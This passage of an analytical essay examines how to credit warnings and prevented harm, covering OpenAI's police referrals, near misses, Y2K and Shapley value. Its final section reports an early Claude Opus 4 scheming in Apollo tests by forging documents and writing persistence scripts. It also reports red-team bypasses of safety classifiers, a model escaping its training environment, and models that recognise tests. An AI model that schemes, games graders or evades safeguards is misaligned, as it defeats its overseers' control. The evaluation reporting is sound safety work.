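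If a referral usually leads to a short visit from a police officer, that condition is easy to meet. Few people would accept a school shooting to spare 400 households such a visit. But if one referral in 20 puts an innocent person in custody for two months, preventing one attack would mean locking up about 20 innocent people, and the choice becomes much harder.

A referral can lead to a long detention. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Brazilian farmer whom police accused of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody and now has to wear an electronic tag and stay away from his son. He may be guilty, though his lawyer denies it. The lawyer also complains that OpenAI handed over only the man's messages,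 without ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI can't control what the police do with a referral, but it can make mistakes less likely by sending the whole conversation.

Referrals also affect people whom OpenAI never reports. Futurism collected objections from users after OpenAI acknowledged that it passes some conversations to the police. One public defender worried about lawyers who use AI to sift through evidence. Altman had recently argued that talking to ChatGPT should be as private as talking to a therapist, lawyer or doctor. If people with violent thoughts stop confiding in ChatGPT, some will lose a chance to be talked out of them, and OpenAI will lose some warning signs. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

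The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI had a worse reason for thinking about the number of referrals. According to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge, B.C. lawsuits filed in California court against OpenAI*, they claim it feared setting a precedent that would force it to report every user its safety team caught planning violence, which would show the public how many there were. Hiding the problem would be a terrible reason not to call the police, but executives would have been right to think about a general rule, since nobody can tell in advance which of 400 similar accounts belongs to the attacker.

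Van Rootselaar's account was already unusual when the dozen employees discussed it. An automated system had flagged it, human reviewers had found it bad enough to ban, and some of the staff wanted to call the police. If this evidence implied even a 1% chance of an attack, a call was worthwhile as long as the police were likely to respond mildly. Van Rootselaar also told ChatGPT at some point that she was a minor with mental health problems. If she did so before the ban, OpenAI could have asked the RCMP to check on a troubled teenager, a much less drastic step than reporting a suspected killer. The employees who wanted to call were therefore probably right, and would have been even if she had never attacked anyone.

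It is less clear that a call would have saved anyone. British Columbia claims in its suit that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", but nobody can say that it would have. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI sued over failure to report threat before deadly B.C. shooting* (2026) reports that, according to the plaintiffs, the police had dealt with Van Rootselaar before. Officers who already knew her might have taken a new report more seriously. But their earlier contact with her hadn't prevented the attack, so another visit might not have either.

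### Better judgement or a lower threshold?

OpenAI has since made it easier for staff to refer an account. O'Leary wrote that "several months ago" the company had worked with experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement to refine its criteria. Staff can now refer someone who hasn't mentioned a target, a method and a time. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on 28 April, keeps the phrase "imminent and credible risk" but adds the same flexibility.

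Since O'Leary was writing 16 days after the attack, some of this work must have come before it, which is to OpenAI's credit. But O'Leary doesn't say that staff went back over the accounts they had already banned. If the new criteria were in force by January, applying them to old cases might have led OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar in time.

O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI would refer the account if it were discovered today. That may be true, but everyone who made that assessment knew what Van Rootselaar had done, so hindsight bias could easily have affected it.

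On 30 October OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals between July and September. Rijo points out that it gave no figure for any earlier quarter and didn't say how many users or conversations the referrals came from. It also didn't report how many referrals led to arrests or charges, or how many were mistakes.

OpenAI claimed that the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", and linked to two news reports, one about the Brazilian farmer and the other about a cyberstalking case in Florida. But the farmer left custody on 13 August after 54 days, so the police must have arrested him around 20 June, and OpenAI must have referred him before the quarter it was reporting on. The two cases are weak evidence about the other referrals.

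The total can't show whether OpenAI's staff have become better at recognising dangerous people or are just reporting more people. The invented example shows the difference. The middle column is the team that made 400 referrals, the first is the same team with a stricter threshold, and the last is a more skilled team.

| | Stricter threshold | Lower threshold | Better judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
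| Referrals, out of 10,000 flagged accounts | 99 | 400 | 150 |
| Attackers referred, out of 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Other people referred | 96 | 396 | 146 |
| Share of referrals that concern attackers | 3.0% | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| d′ | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

Lowering the threshold catches one more attacker but also leads to 300 more referrals of harmless people. Better judgement catches the same four attackers with 250 fewer referrals. As with the tornado targets, neither the number of attackers caught nor the share of referrals that proved justified would be enough on its own.

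OpenAI would therefore have to publish how many accounts it flagged, how many its staff reviewed and how many they referred to the police, including figures from before it changed the criteria. It would also need the police to tell it what they found. Arrests are a poor measure, because they depend on local law and on how cautious the police are. A hidden weapon or a written plan is better evidence, because it existed before the referral and remains even if the police prevent an attack.

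OpenAI could count its misses by comparing the names of people charged with serious violence against the accounts it flagged but didn't refer to police. It found Van Rootselaar's second account soon after her name became public, so it can evidently search this way. The count would be too low because some users hide their identity, but it would be much better than having no count.

In March, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to tell the RCMP (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). Solomon presumably wanted to find dangerous people, but OpenAI could also use the old files to test its criteria.

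It could mix the accounts of known attackers with several hundred others, remove the names, and give the accounts to reviewers who don't recognise the cases. Half of the reviewers would apply the criteria from June 2025 and half the current ones. If the second group referred more attackers but no more harmless people, the current criteria would have improved the reviewers' judgement. If it also referred many more harmless people, they would mainly have lowered the threshold for referral. The result would be uncertain with only a handful of attackers, and Van Rootselaar's account will be harder to use once the public has read her messages.

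OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, with "relevant data" on violence prevention. Rijo notes that the company hasn't committed to publishing the number of bans or a breakdown of referrals by country. Without better figures, OpenAI could easily end up referring more people after each attack and fewer after each wrongful arrest.

### The court cases in December 2026

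OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia because they concerned the province's police, mental health care, gun rules and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who had reviewed the attacker's account was based in California.

On 18 November OpenAI and Altman asked the judge to dismiss all 41 suits. According to McIntyre, they argue that they had no duty to warn the police, and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games.

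Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, bases his argument for a duty to warn on a California rule that psychotherapists must protect people their patients threaten. He says ChatGPT played a similar role for Van Rootselaar. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

The rule comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which California's Supreme Court decided in 1976. A student had told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the student and let him go. The psychologist's superior then ordered no further action to detain him, and about two months later the student killed her. In the plaintiffs' account of Tumbler Ridge, a superior likewise decided against acting on a professional's warning. *Tarasoff* also shows that telling the police may not prevent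 a murder. One important difference is that the psychologist had met his patient, whereas OpenAI's reviewers had only read a stranger's messages.

A ruling on this duty wouldn't settle whether OpenAI made a good decision, because the company could have been wrong not to call the police even if the law didn't require it to.

OpenAI has also tried to keep much of the evidence private. In October it asked British Columbia's Supreme Court to review the provincial privacy commissioner's order to hand over documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). In California it wanted the chat logs kept secret, citing the RCMP's investigation and the province's privacy law. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected this on 3 December, noting that the RCMP hadn't asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it.

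Corley ordered the release of the logs on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. She gave the two sides 14 days to discuss how to submit those conversations under seal. As of 5 December, no court had decided whether OpenAI was negligent.

The logs should make it easier to judge the June 2025 decision, as long as readers separate the messages sent before the ban from those sent later. The public won't yet see the passages about weapons, which may have worried the reviewers most. Readers also won't learn from the logs what the dozen employees told each other or who ended the discussion.

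## How can credit be given for harm that did not happen?

Suppose OpenAI had called the police in June 2025, and a visit from officers had led Van Rootselaar to give up the idea of an attack. Eight people in Tumbler Ridge would be alive, and nobody would know that the call had saved them. The file would show a referral and a visit to a teenager who never attacked anyone, just like the files of hundreds of harmless people.

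### How firefighting crowds out prevention

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) takes its title from an engineer at a car company. Repenning and Sterman, management researchers at MIT, did more than a dozen case studies, in industries from semiconductors to oil, to find out why companies so often adopt good improvement methods and then drop them.

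In their model, a factory's output depends on how long people work and on how much each hour of work produces, which they call capability. A manager whose factory misses its target can push people to work harder, which raises output at once but only for as long as the extra effort lasts. The manager could instead have people find and remove the causes of breakdowns. This raises the output of every later hour, but takes months for a simple process and sometimes years for a complex one like product development.

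Workers have little time to spare, so under pressure to produce they soon cut back on maintenance and training. For a while this seems to work, because a machine doesn't break down the day after a missed service. Then breakdowns increase, output falls and the manager pushes harder, which leaves even less time for maintenance. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

Managers can easily learn the wrong lesson from pressuring workers to produce more. Suppose a factory manager presses each worker for six more productive hours a week. The workers find two by cutting breaks and take the other four from maintenance and training without telling anyone. The manager sees six extra hours, decides that the workers had been slacking, and overestimates the effect of the pressure by a factor of three. The breakdowns come so much later that nobody connects them with the pressure.

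Companies then promote the people who rescue late projects, and those people tend to promote others like themselves. A project leader told the researchers, "Frankly, that's how I got where I've gotten."

A safety team can get stuck the same way. If its members spend every week on urgent questions about the next release, they never build the automated tests that would have answered half of those questions.

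Prevention can also look like a failure at first. In 1994 BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, started a programme of planned maintenance, and its maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months. An executive who judged the programme then would probably have cancelled it. But pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998, and Repenning and Sterman put the programme's benefits at $43 million a year, for a cost of $320,000.

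Repenning and Sterman built their theory partly from the cases they use to illustrate it, so those cases can't show how common the trap is. *The Capability Trap* extends the idea to American health care and a fatal bridge collapse in Minneapolis.

### Voters and natural disasters

Voters don't seem to reward prevention much either. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in US counties with their votes in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, allowing for lasting differences between counties and for national swings.

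The president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote where disaster relief spending rose from $1 to $10 per person. That is an estimated one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect on votes, even when a project was very large or began and ended within one presidential term. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

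Voters rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and not spending on public work like clearing debris. They may simply like receiving money, so the invisibility of prevented harm may not be the main reason they don't reward prevention.

Other researchers think voters are more open to prevention than this suggests. *Preparation versus relief* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2021) describes a study in which Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino found that people oppose preparedness spending mainly because they don't know its advantages over relief. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* argues that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. But people can say they support preparedness without basing their votes on it.

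Healy and Malhotra also estimated how much preparedness saves. When a county's preparedness spending over two election cycles was 1% higher, disaster damage in the next cycle was about 0.105% lower. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so a 1% increase would save $49.4 million. It would cost $6.7 million, so each dollar spent would save $7.37. A flood barrier lasts longer than four years, so they added the later savings, assuming 4% interest and 6% wear a year, and got about $15 for each dollar.

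These figures are less exact than they look. The published margin of error implies that the saving in one cycle could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13. Healy and Malhotra also added $1 per person to each county's spending before taking logarithms. A 1% rise in spending therefore raises their measure by less than 1%, especially in counties that received little, so the true saving is probably lower than $7.37. They also warn that the next project may be less useful than the average one if the government has already done the most urgent work. Preparedness probably still saves more than it costs, but the $15 figure does not establish the return on any particular flood barrier.

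### Near misses that look like successes

A near miss, in which only luck or a late safeguard prevents serious harm, should count in favor of the people who warned about the danger, but observers often treat it as a success.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and people who worked for NASA to rate a fictional manager of an uncrewed space mission. Under time pressure, the manager had skipped an investigation of a possible design flaw. In one version, the mission went well. In another, the flaw caused trouble, but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be in a helpful position. In a third, the spacecraft was lost. People rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the clean success, and significantly lower after the failure, though the manager had made the same decisions each time.

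In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who didn't. Expertise doesn't seem to protect against this. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes a 2011 study in which professional risk experts, like the general public, took fewer precautions against floods and hurricanes after a near miss.

Treating a near miss as evidence of safety is a serious mistake, because a near miss can be as informative as a disaster. Suppose an observer thinks a company's test environment is equally likely to be leaky, with AI agents escaping in 10% of tests, or sound, with agents escaping in 1%. In both cases, half of all escapes do serious harm. A harmless escape then has a probability of 5% in the leaky environment and 0.5% in the sound one, so seeing one should raise the observer's confidence that the environment is leaky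 from 50% to 91%. A harmful escape has the same probabilities and should raise it by the same amount. A test with no escape should lower it to 48%. An observer who treats a harmless escape like a test with no escape will therefore become less confident that the environment is leaky when they should become more confident.

In *Close encounters*, Dillon distinguishes "resilient" near misses, which people remember as a disaster they avoided, from "vulnerable" ones, which they remember as a disaster that almost happened. People take more precautions after an account that stresses how close the harm came. An assessor reporting an agent's escape should therefore describe what the agent could have reached, as well as stating that it reached nothing.

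Dillon also cites a study of Hurricane Bertha, which missed South Carolina in 1996 after people there had evacuated. The study found that this had only a minor influence on their decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that year, so one false alarm doesn't always destroy trust in the next warning.

### Estimating what would have happened

Because of the selective labels problem, anyone who claims to have prevented harm has to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

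One approach is to compare places that acted with similar places that didn't. After 1991 the chemical company Du Pont used a simulation game to teach its staff the value of planned maintenance. At plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20%. At 23 comparable plants that hadn't, they rose by 7%. If the other plants show what would have happened anyway, the programme lowered costs by 27 percentage points, more than the 20 that a before-and-after comparison would suggest.

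That is a large assumption, because Repenning and Sterman don't report that anyone chose the plants at random, and plants with keener managers may have been more likely both to join and to cut costs anyway. The comparison also fails if the programme affected the other plants, for instance by taking their best mechanics or giving them ideas.

When the whole world acts to prevent a harm, no country is left for comparison, so researchers have to model a world in which nobody acted. The best-known example is the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone. Governments agreed to cut production of these gases in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later tightened the treaty until production nearly ended.

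In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (2009), Paul Newman and colleagues simulated the atmosphere without any controls. The simulated world had lost 17% of its ozone by 2020, compared with 1980, and 67% by 2065. In 2021, Sasha Madronich and colleagues estimated that the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that regulates CFCs, will prevent about 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million deaths from it among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

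Scientists can check the chemistry in such a model against real measurements, but they can't check the assumption about what people would have done. Newman and colleagues assumed that production would grow by 3% a year, which would bring it to ten times its 1987 level by 2065. At 1% a year, it would only double. They also assumed governments would never react, even as the ozone layer collapsed. That seems unlikely, since the United States had already restricted the gases in spray cans in 1978. The 67% is a fair estimate of the difference between the treaty and no action at all, but the difference between the treaty and a similar one ten years later would be much smaller.

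Estimates over shorter periods depend less on these assumptions. In *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* (2015), Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues calculated that without the treaty the Antarctic ozone hole would have been about 40% larger by 2013.

People can get credit for a warning that helps prevent the harm it predicts. Molina and Rowland, who warned that CFCs could deplete the ozone layer, shared a Nobel Prize in 1995. It helped that other scientists could test their chemistry, and that the ozone hole, which British researchers reported in 1985, showed the damage happening before the Montreal Protocol could stop it.

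Where disasters are rare, an organisation can count near misses instead. If there is one disaster for every 100 near misses, a safety programme that cuts near misses from 300 a year to 200 prevents about one disaster a year. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich's *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), which claimed that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury.

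This assumes that the ratio stays the same, but it may change. A company could prevent hundreds of small data leaks without fixing the fault that would let an agent take over its servers. It also assumes that staff report near misses equally well before and after. Design World describes a study of two decades of in-flight anomalies on uncrewed NASA missions, which found that the agency recognised near misses better when its leaders stressed safety. The number of recorded near misses could therefore rise as an organisation becomes safer, and a manager who rewards a falling count may teach people to stop reporting.

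### The year-2000 problem

Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so engineers feared that the programs would treat 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent years finding and repairing the faulty code. Estimates of the worldwide cost usually range from $300 billion to $600 billion. On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong, and many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated.

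Some systems did fail. A ground station that processed images from American spy satellites broke down, and a computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, so more than 150 of them received wrong results from Down's syndrome tests. These cases show that the fault was real, but not how much harm it would have done without the repairs.

The Australian economist John Quiggin made the best case that much of the money spent on Y2K repairs was wasted. In *The Y2K Scare* (2005), he pointed out that countries that had done little, and small businesses and schools that had hardly prepared, also had few problems. He thought it would often have been cheaper to wait and fix whatever broke.

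A US Senate committee had considered the same puzzle in its final report in 2000. Part of its explanation was that many countries that started late relied less on computers and could learn from those that started early. They also ran much of the same software, so a repair by an American software company also protected its customers in Italy or Russia.

Suppose two countries would each have had 100 serious failures, but software companies' repairs prevent 90 in each. One country then spends heavily on its own systems and prevents eight more, while the other does nothing. The first ends up with two failures and the second with ten. Comparing the countries gives a reasonable estimate of the eight failures that local spending prevented, but it can't detect the 90 that the companies' repairs prevented in each country.

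Comparisons with countries that spent little can therefore show that others overspent on their less important systems, and Quiggin is probably right that some did. But we can't infer from these comparisons what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything.

Engineers could test individual systems more directly by setting the clock on an unrepaired copy forward to 2000 and seeing what broke. If a bank's copy failed to process payments, the people who repaired the bank's system deserved credit, whatever happened in Italy. An organisation that wants credit for prevention should keep these results, because it can't easily recreate them after replacing the old system.

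### The 54 plots

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was collecting records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. Officials defended the NSA's surveillance by saying it had helped in 54 terrorism cases. People soon began saying instead that phone surveillance had stopped 54 plots.

The number covered two programmes. One collected the phone records, which showed who had called whom but not what they said. The other collected from American companies the emails and other communications of foreigners abroad. The number shrank as senators and official reviewers asked more precise questions.

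| What is being counted | Cases |
|---|---|
| Terrorism cases in which either programme helped | 54 |
| Cases the NSA's director described as disrupted plots | 42 |
| Cases with some connection to the United States | 13 |
| Cases in which the phone records helped | 12 |
| Cases in which, officials said, they would have failed without the phone records | 1 or 2 |
| Attacks that reviewers found the phone records had helped to disrupt | 0 |

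The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, gave the breakdown of the 54 cases that June. In October, Senator Patrick Leahy asked him whether only one of those cases involved terrorist activity that would have gone ahead without the phone records. Alexander agreed, though he thought his deputy had said two.

The clearest case was Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent about $8,500 to the Somali group al-Shabaab. This was a serious crime, but not a plot to attack the United States. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency whose members could read the classified files, reported in January 2014 that it had found no case in which the phone records had directly helped disrupt an attack. It thought the FBI might well have found Moalin without them.

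The officials' original claim wasn't exactly false, because the phone records may have "helped" in 12 cases by confirming what investigators already knew. But most listeners took it as a claim about what would have happened without the programme, and for the phone records that claim was almost entirely wrong. By contrast, the same board concluded in July 2014 that the other programme had helped to uncover terrorists and plots that the government hadn't known about.

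Officials also argued that the phone records were useful when they showed that a foreign plot had no American connection. This is a benefit because investigators can then look elsewhere, but it is different from stopping an attack, and people should value it separately.

### What should a claim of prevention contain?

Suppose the chief executive accepts the biologist's warning this time and delays the release for a month so that engineers can fix the model. The delay costs $20 million, and a year passes without an attack. The biologist would like some credit for the warning, but a colleague in sales objects to the money lost.

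The biologist should first name the harm, in this case a biological attack injuring at least ten people within a year of the release. "We made the model safer" is too vague to check. The claim should also identify the action and give direct evidence that it worked. If the unfixed model corrected the dangerous procedure in 14 of 20 attempts and the fixed model did so in only one of 20, another tester can confirm that the fix made a difference.

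The credit also depends on what the company would have done without the warning. If it would never have fixed the model, the biologist can claim a whole year of protection. If engineers would have made the same fix in a routine update two weeks after release, the delay removed only two weeks of risk. At 5% a year, that is a risk of about 0.2%, or an expected loss of $1.9 million if an attack would cost $1 billion. The delay would then have cost more than it was worth, even though the fix was excellent.

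The estimate should be a range. Suppose the company would never have made the fix without the warning, the yearly chance of an attack was between 1% and 5%, and the fix removed between half and all of the danger. The delay then lowered the chance of an attack by between 0.5 and 5 percentage points, which is worth between $5 million and $50 million. The biologist can fairly say that the delay may have been worth $20 million, but saying "We prevented a biological attack" would overstate the achievement at least twentyfold.

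A team that does this for many releases can add up the fractions. It should include the delays that turned out to be pointless, and it should choose its method before it knows the results so that it can't pick the most flattering comparison each time. OpenAI said that its police referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, but it gave no comparison or range.

### Dividing credit between teams

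An estimate of the harm that one person or team prevented must also allow for the work of others. Suppose an AI company would have ten serious cases of misuse in a year if nobody tried to prevent them. A red team finds tricks that engineers then block, which alone would prevent six cases. Misuse investigators close dangerous accounts, which alone would prevent five. Together the teams prevent eight, because some of their work overlaps.

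The red team alone would have prevented six cases and the investigators alone five, while together they prevented eight. If each team claims what it would have prevented alone, they claim 11 cases in total, more than were prevented. If each claims only the cases that would not have been prevented without it, the red team claims three and the investigators two, and nobody gets credit for the other three.

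The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution in *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953). In his method, each team's credit is what it would add by joining the teams before it, averaged over every possible order of joining.

| Order | Red team adds | Investigators add |
|---|---|---|
| Red team joins first | 6 | 2 |
| Investigators join first | 3 | 5 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **4.5** | **3.5** |

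The shares now add up to eight. For two teams, A and B, the formula is

A's share = ½ × (what A prevents alone) + ½ × (what both prevent − what B prevents alone)

Shapley proved that this is the only method that always meets four reasonable conditions: the shares add up to the total, teams that contribute equally get equal shares, a team that never adds anything gets nothing, and a team's share of two problems combined is the sum of its shares from each.

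The method also works for a warning. If the biologist can't delay a release and the chief executive would delay it only if warned, neither would prevent the harm alone, so they share the credit equally. If the chief executive would have ordered the same delay anyway, the biologist gets no credit, however good the memo was. That seems right as credit for preventing harm, but the biologist may still deserve praise for sound work.

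Shapley's formula needs estimates of what each team would have prevented alone, and these are as uncertain as any other claim about what would have happened. The result also depends on how people are grouped into teams. If delaying a release required the biologist, the biologist's manager and the chief executive all to act, each gets a third of the credit. The biologist and the manager therefore get two thirds between them if they are counted separately, but only half if they are counted as one safety team. A company should therefore decide who counts as a team before it works out who deserves a bonus.

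## What evidence is there of AI warnings that were acted on?

AI companies have acted on many warnings, but it is often hard to tell whether a warning changed a decision. The clearest cases are security flaws that government testers reported and companies quickly fixed. More expensive decisions, such as withholding a model, usually had several causes.

Good evidence that a company acted on a warning requires a dated warning, a later change of plan, and some reason to think the company wouldn't have changed its plan anyway. Most cases don't meet the last requirement.

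| Warning or event | What the company did | Does it show that a warning changed a decision? |
|---|---|---|
| US testers found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent (July 2025) | Fixed them within one business day | Yes |
| British testers reported more than a dozen flaws in OpenAI's safeguards (from May 2025) | Fixed some of them | Yes, for the ones it fixed |
| Apollo Research advised against deploying an early Claude Opus 4 (spring 2025) | Changed the training, then released a later version | Partly, because Anthropic's own testers had found the same problem |
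| OpenAI found evidence that Astra was dangerously good at hacking (August 2026) | Added monitoring and paused some training | Yes for the monitoring, partly for the pause |
| OpenAI's researchers raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Withheld the model | Probably |
| An OpenAI model escaped its training environment (20 September 2026) | Paused training until 1 October | No, an incident prompted the pause |
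| OpenAI feared misuse of GPT-2 (February 2019) | Released it in stages | Yes, but the delay may have prevented nothing |

### Flaws that government testers reported

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test models under voluntary agreements with the companies. In July 2025 OpenAI worked with CAISI to find flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites for its users. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI's testers found two flaws but at first thought other protections made them useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

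OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them, so the report very likely prompted the fix. It is much less clear how much harm the fix prevented, because the product was already public and somebody else might have reported the flaws a week later. If the testers had stopped at their first conclusion, they would have missed the flaws, and it would have looked as though there was nothing to report.

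AISI began testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to product changes, better enforcement of OpenAI's policies or extra training for its classifiers, but OpenAI doesn't say how many led to each. The testers had help that criminals wouldn't get, including models with some guardrails removed and a promise that OpenAI wouldn't ban their accounts, so some of the flaws would have been much harder for an outsider to find.

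Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on the classifiers that protected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Government testers got past early versions by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the content, and Anthropic patched this flaw. Another attack disguised harmful conversations so well that Anthropic redesigned the system instead of patching a single flaw. Anthropic says testers found flaws both before and after release, but doesn't say how many.

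Flaws like these are usually cheap to fix. If a fix costs $10,000 and an attack would do $10 million of damage, then under the cost-loss rule the fix is worth making whenever the chance of an attack is above 0.1%. These cases therefore show that companies act on warnings when the fix is cheap, but they are weak evidence of how the same companies would respond to a request for a month's delay.

### Apollo Research and the early Claude Opus 4

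In spring 2025 Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early version of Claude Opus 4 for scheming, which means secretly working against the people in charge of it. Apollo gave the model a goal inside an invented company, such as promoting renewable energy, and put it in situations where deception would help. In one version of the tests they told the model that nothing else mattered, and in another they only stated the goal.

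The early model schemed more than any other model Apollo had studied. In the most extreme case, it forged a legal commitment with signatures from regulators, drafted a fake press release and wrote scripts to restore its preferred policy if somebody removed it. The scripts probably wouldn't have worked, because the model had set them up wrongly. Apollo thought the model wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe but advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally.

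Anthropic published this advice in its system card for Claude 4, a document of test results released with the model on 22 May. Anthropic's own testers had seen much the same behaviour. Early versions obeyed many harmful instructions in the system prompt, where a developer tells the model how to behave. Staff investigated and found they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that included such instructions. They restored it and made several other changes, because they didn't think the missing data was the only cause. Early versions had almost always complied when the system prompt asked them to help sell sham medical products, but the final model complied about as rarely as older Claude models.

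The system card records that Apollo gave a warning before the release and that Anthropic found a specific, embarrassing fault. Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model, so readers can't tell from the card whether the changes solved the problem Apollo had found. Anthropic wrote only that it believed, from similar scenarios, that the model now behaved roughly like other deployed models. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* called it strange that Anthropic hadn't hired Apollo again for the final version.

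Apollo Research tested the released model afterwards. *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* reports that scheming fell by about half when the testers only stated the goal, with improvements on five tasks and a worse result on one. There was no significant change when they told the model that nothing but the goal mattered.

These results only partly support Anthropic's belief. Even after the improvement, Opus 4 schemed more than any of Anthropic's Sonnet models. Anthropic had also attributed Apollo's findings largely to the model's obedience to harmful instructions. If that was right, one might expect the fix to help most where the instructions were strongest, and it didn't. But "nothing else matters" isn't itself a harmful instruction, so the missing dataset may not have covered it.

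It is unclear how much of the improvement was due to Apollo. In a later report on sabotage risk, Anthropic (2025) wrote that its alignment tests had influenced training mainly "at a high level", for instance by affecting how much safety training it used. The report doesn't separate Apollo's influence from that of Anthropic's own testers. If either team's findings would have been enough on their own, Shapley's method gives each team half the credit.

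Apollo isn't sure its advice was right. Its testers didn't know how Anthropic had trained the model or what safeguards it planned, and they found it hard to predict real behaviour from such artificial tests. Some readers also misunderstood the advice. Apollo now thinks it should have recommended finding the cause of the scheming and doing more safety training before deployment, which is close to what Anthropic did. That would have been a better warning because it names something the company can do.

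The warning carries more weight because Apollo doesn't warn about everything. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists 16 pre-release assessments between August 2024 and July 2026, and many were reassuring. For example, Apollo thought GPT-4.5 posed less risk of scheming than o1, an earlier OpenAI model, and that GPT-5.2 was unlikely to be capable of causing a catastrophe by scheming. In February 2026, Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody knows whether all the reassuring verdicts were correct.

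### What a before-and-after result proves

Apollo's retest of Opus 4 is a good example of how to show that a fix worked. Apollo, an outside evaluator, ran the same tests on both versions and reported the tasks where the newer one did worse. It also hadn't given Anthropic the full details of the tests, so Anthropic couldn't easily have trained the model to pass them.

Weaker comparisons can mislead even when everyone is honest. Suppose testers run 40 tests, with 20 attempts each, on a model that misbehaves in 10% of attempts on every test. By luck, one or two tests will probably show five or more failures. If the testers rerun only those, an unchanged model will average two failures per test, which looks like a big improvement. Apollo avoided this by combining the results of all seven tasks.

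A fix can also work by making the model more cautious about everything. The Claude 4 system card includes a check on this, a test that mixed malicious and harmless coding requests. Claude Opus 4 scored 88% without its safeguards and close to 100% with them. A model that refused every request would have failed the harmless ones, so the improvement can't have come just from refusing more readily.

In its work with OpenAI, AISI looked for new attacks after each round of fixes. Rerunning the old attacks would have proved little, because a human attacker would try something else. AISI thought the protections became substantially stronger. By the end, developing an attack that worked on everything took sophisticated techniques and set off so many alerts that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they finished.

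Comparisons from 2026 are harder to interpret because models increasingly recognise tests. In its work on Opus 4, Apollo found that models said they were being tested and acted on that belief in less than 1% of cases. By September 2025 it found strong signs of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in May 2026 it found the highest rate yet in Meta's Muse Spark. A fall from 14 failures to one may therefore mean that engineers fixed the model, or that the newer version is better at recognising the test. In July 2026 Apollo published research suggesting a related problem. It found that the training that companies use for their products makes models more inclined to do whatever they think a grader will reward.

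Apollo also compared GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with earlier versions for OpenAI's 2026 system cards and found no evidence of substantially higher risk. This result is reassuring about late changes to the models, but it isn't evidence of a successful fix, because Apollo's summaries don't describe a serious fault in the earlier versions.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the two pauses

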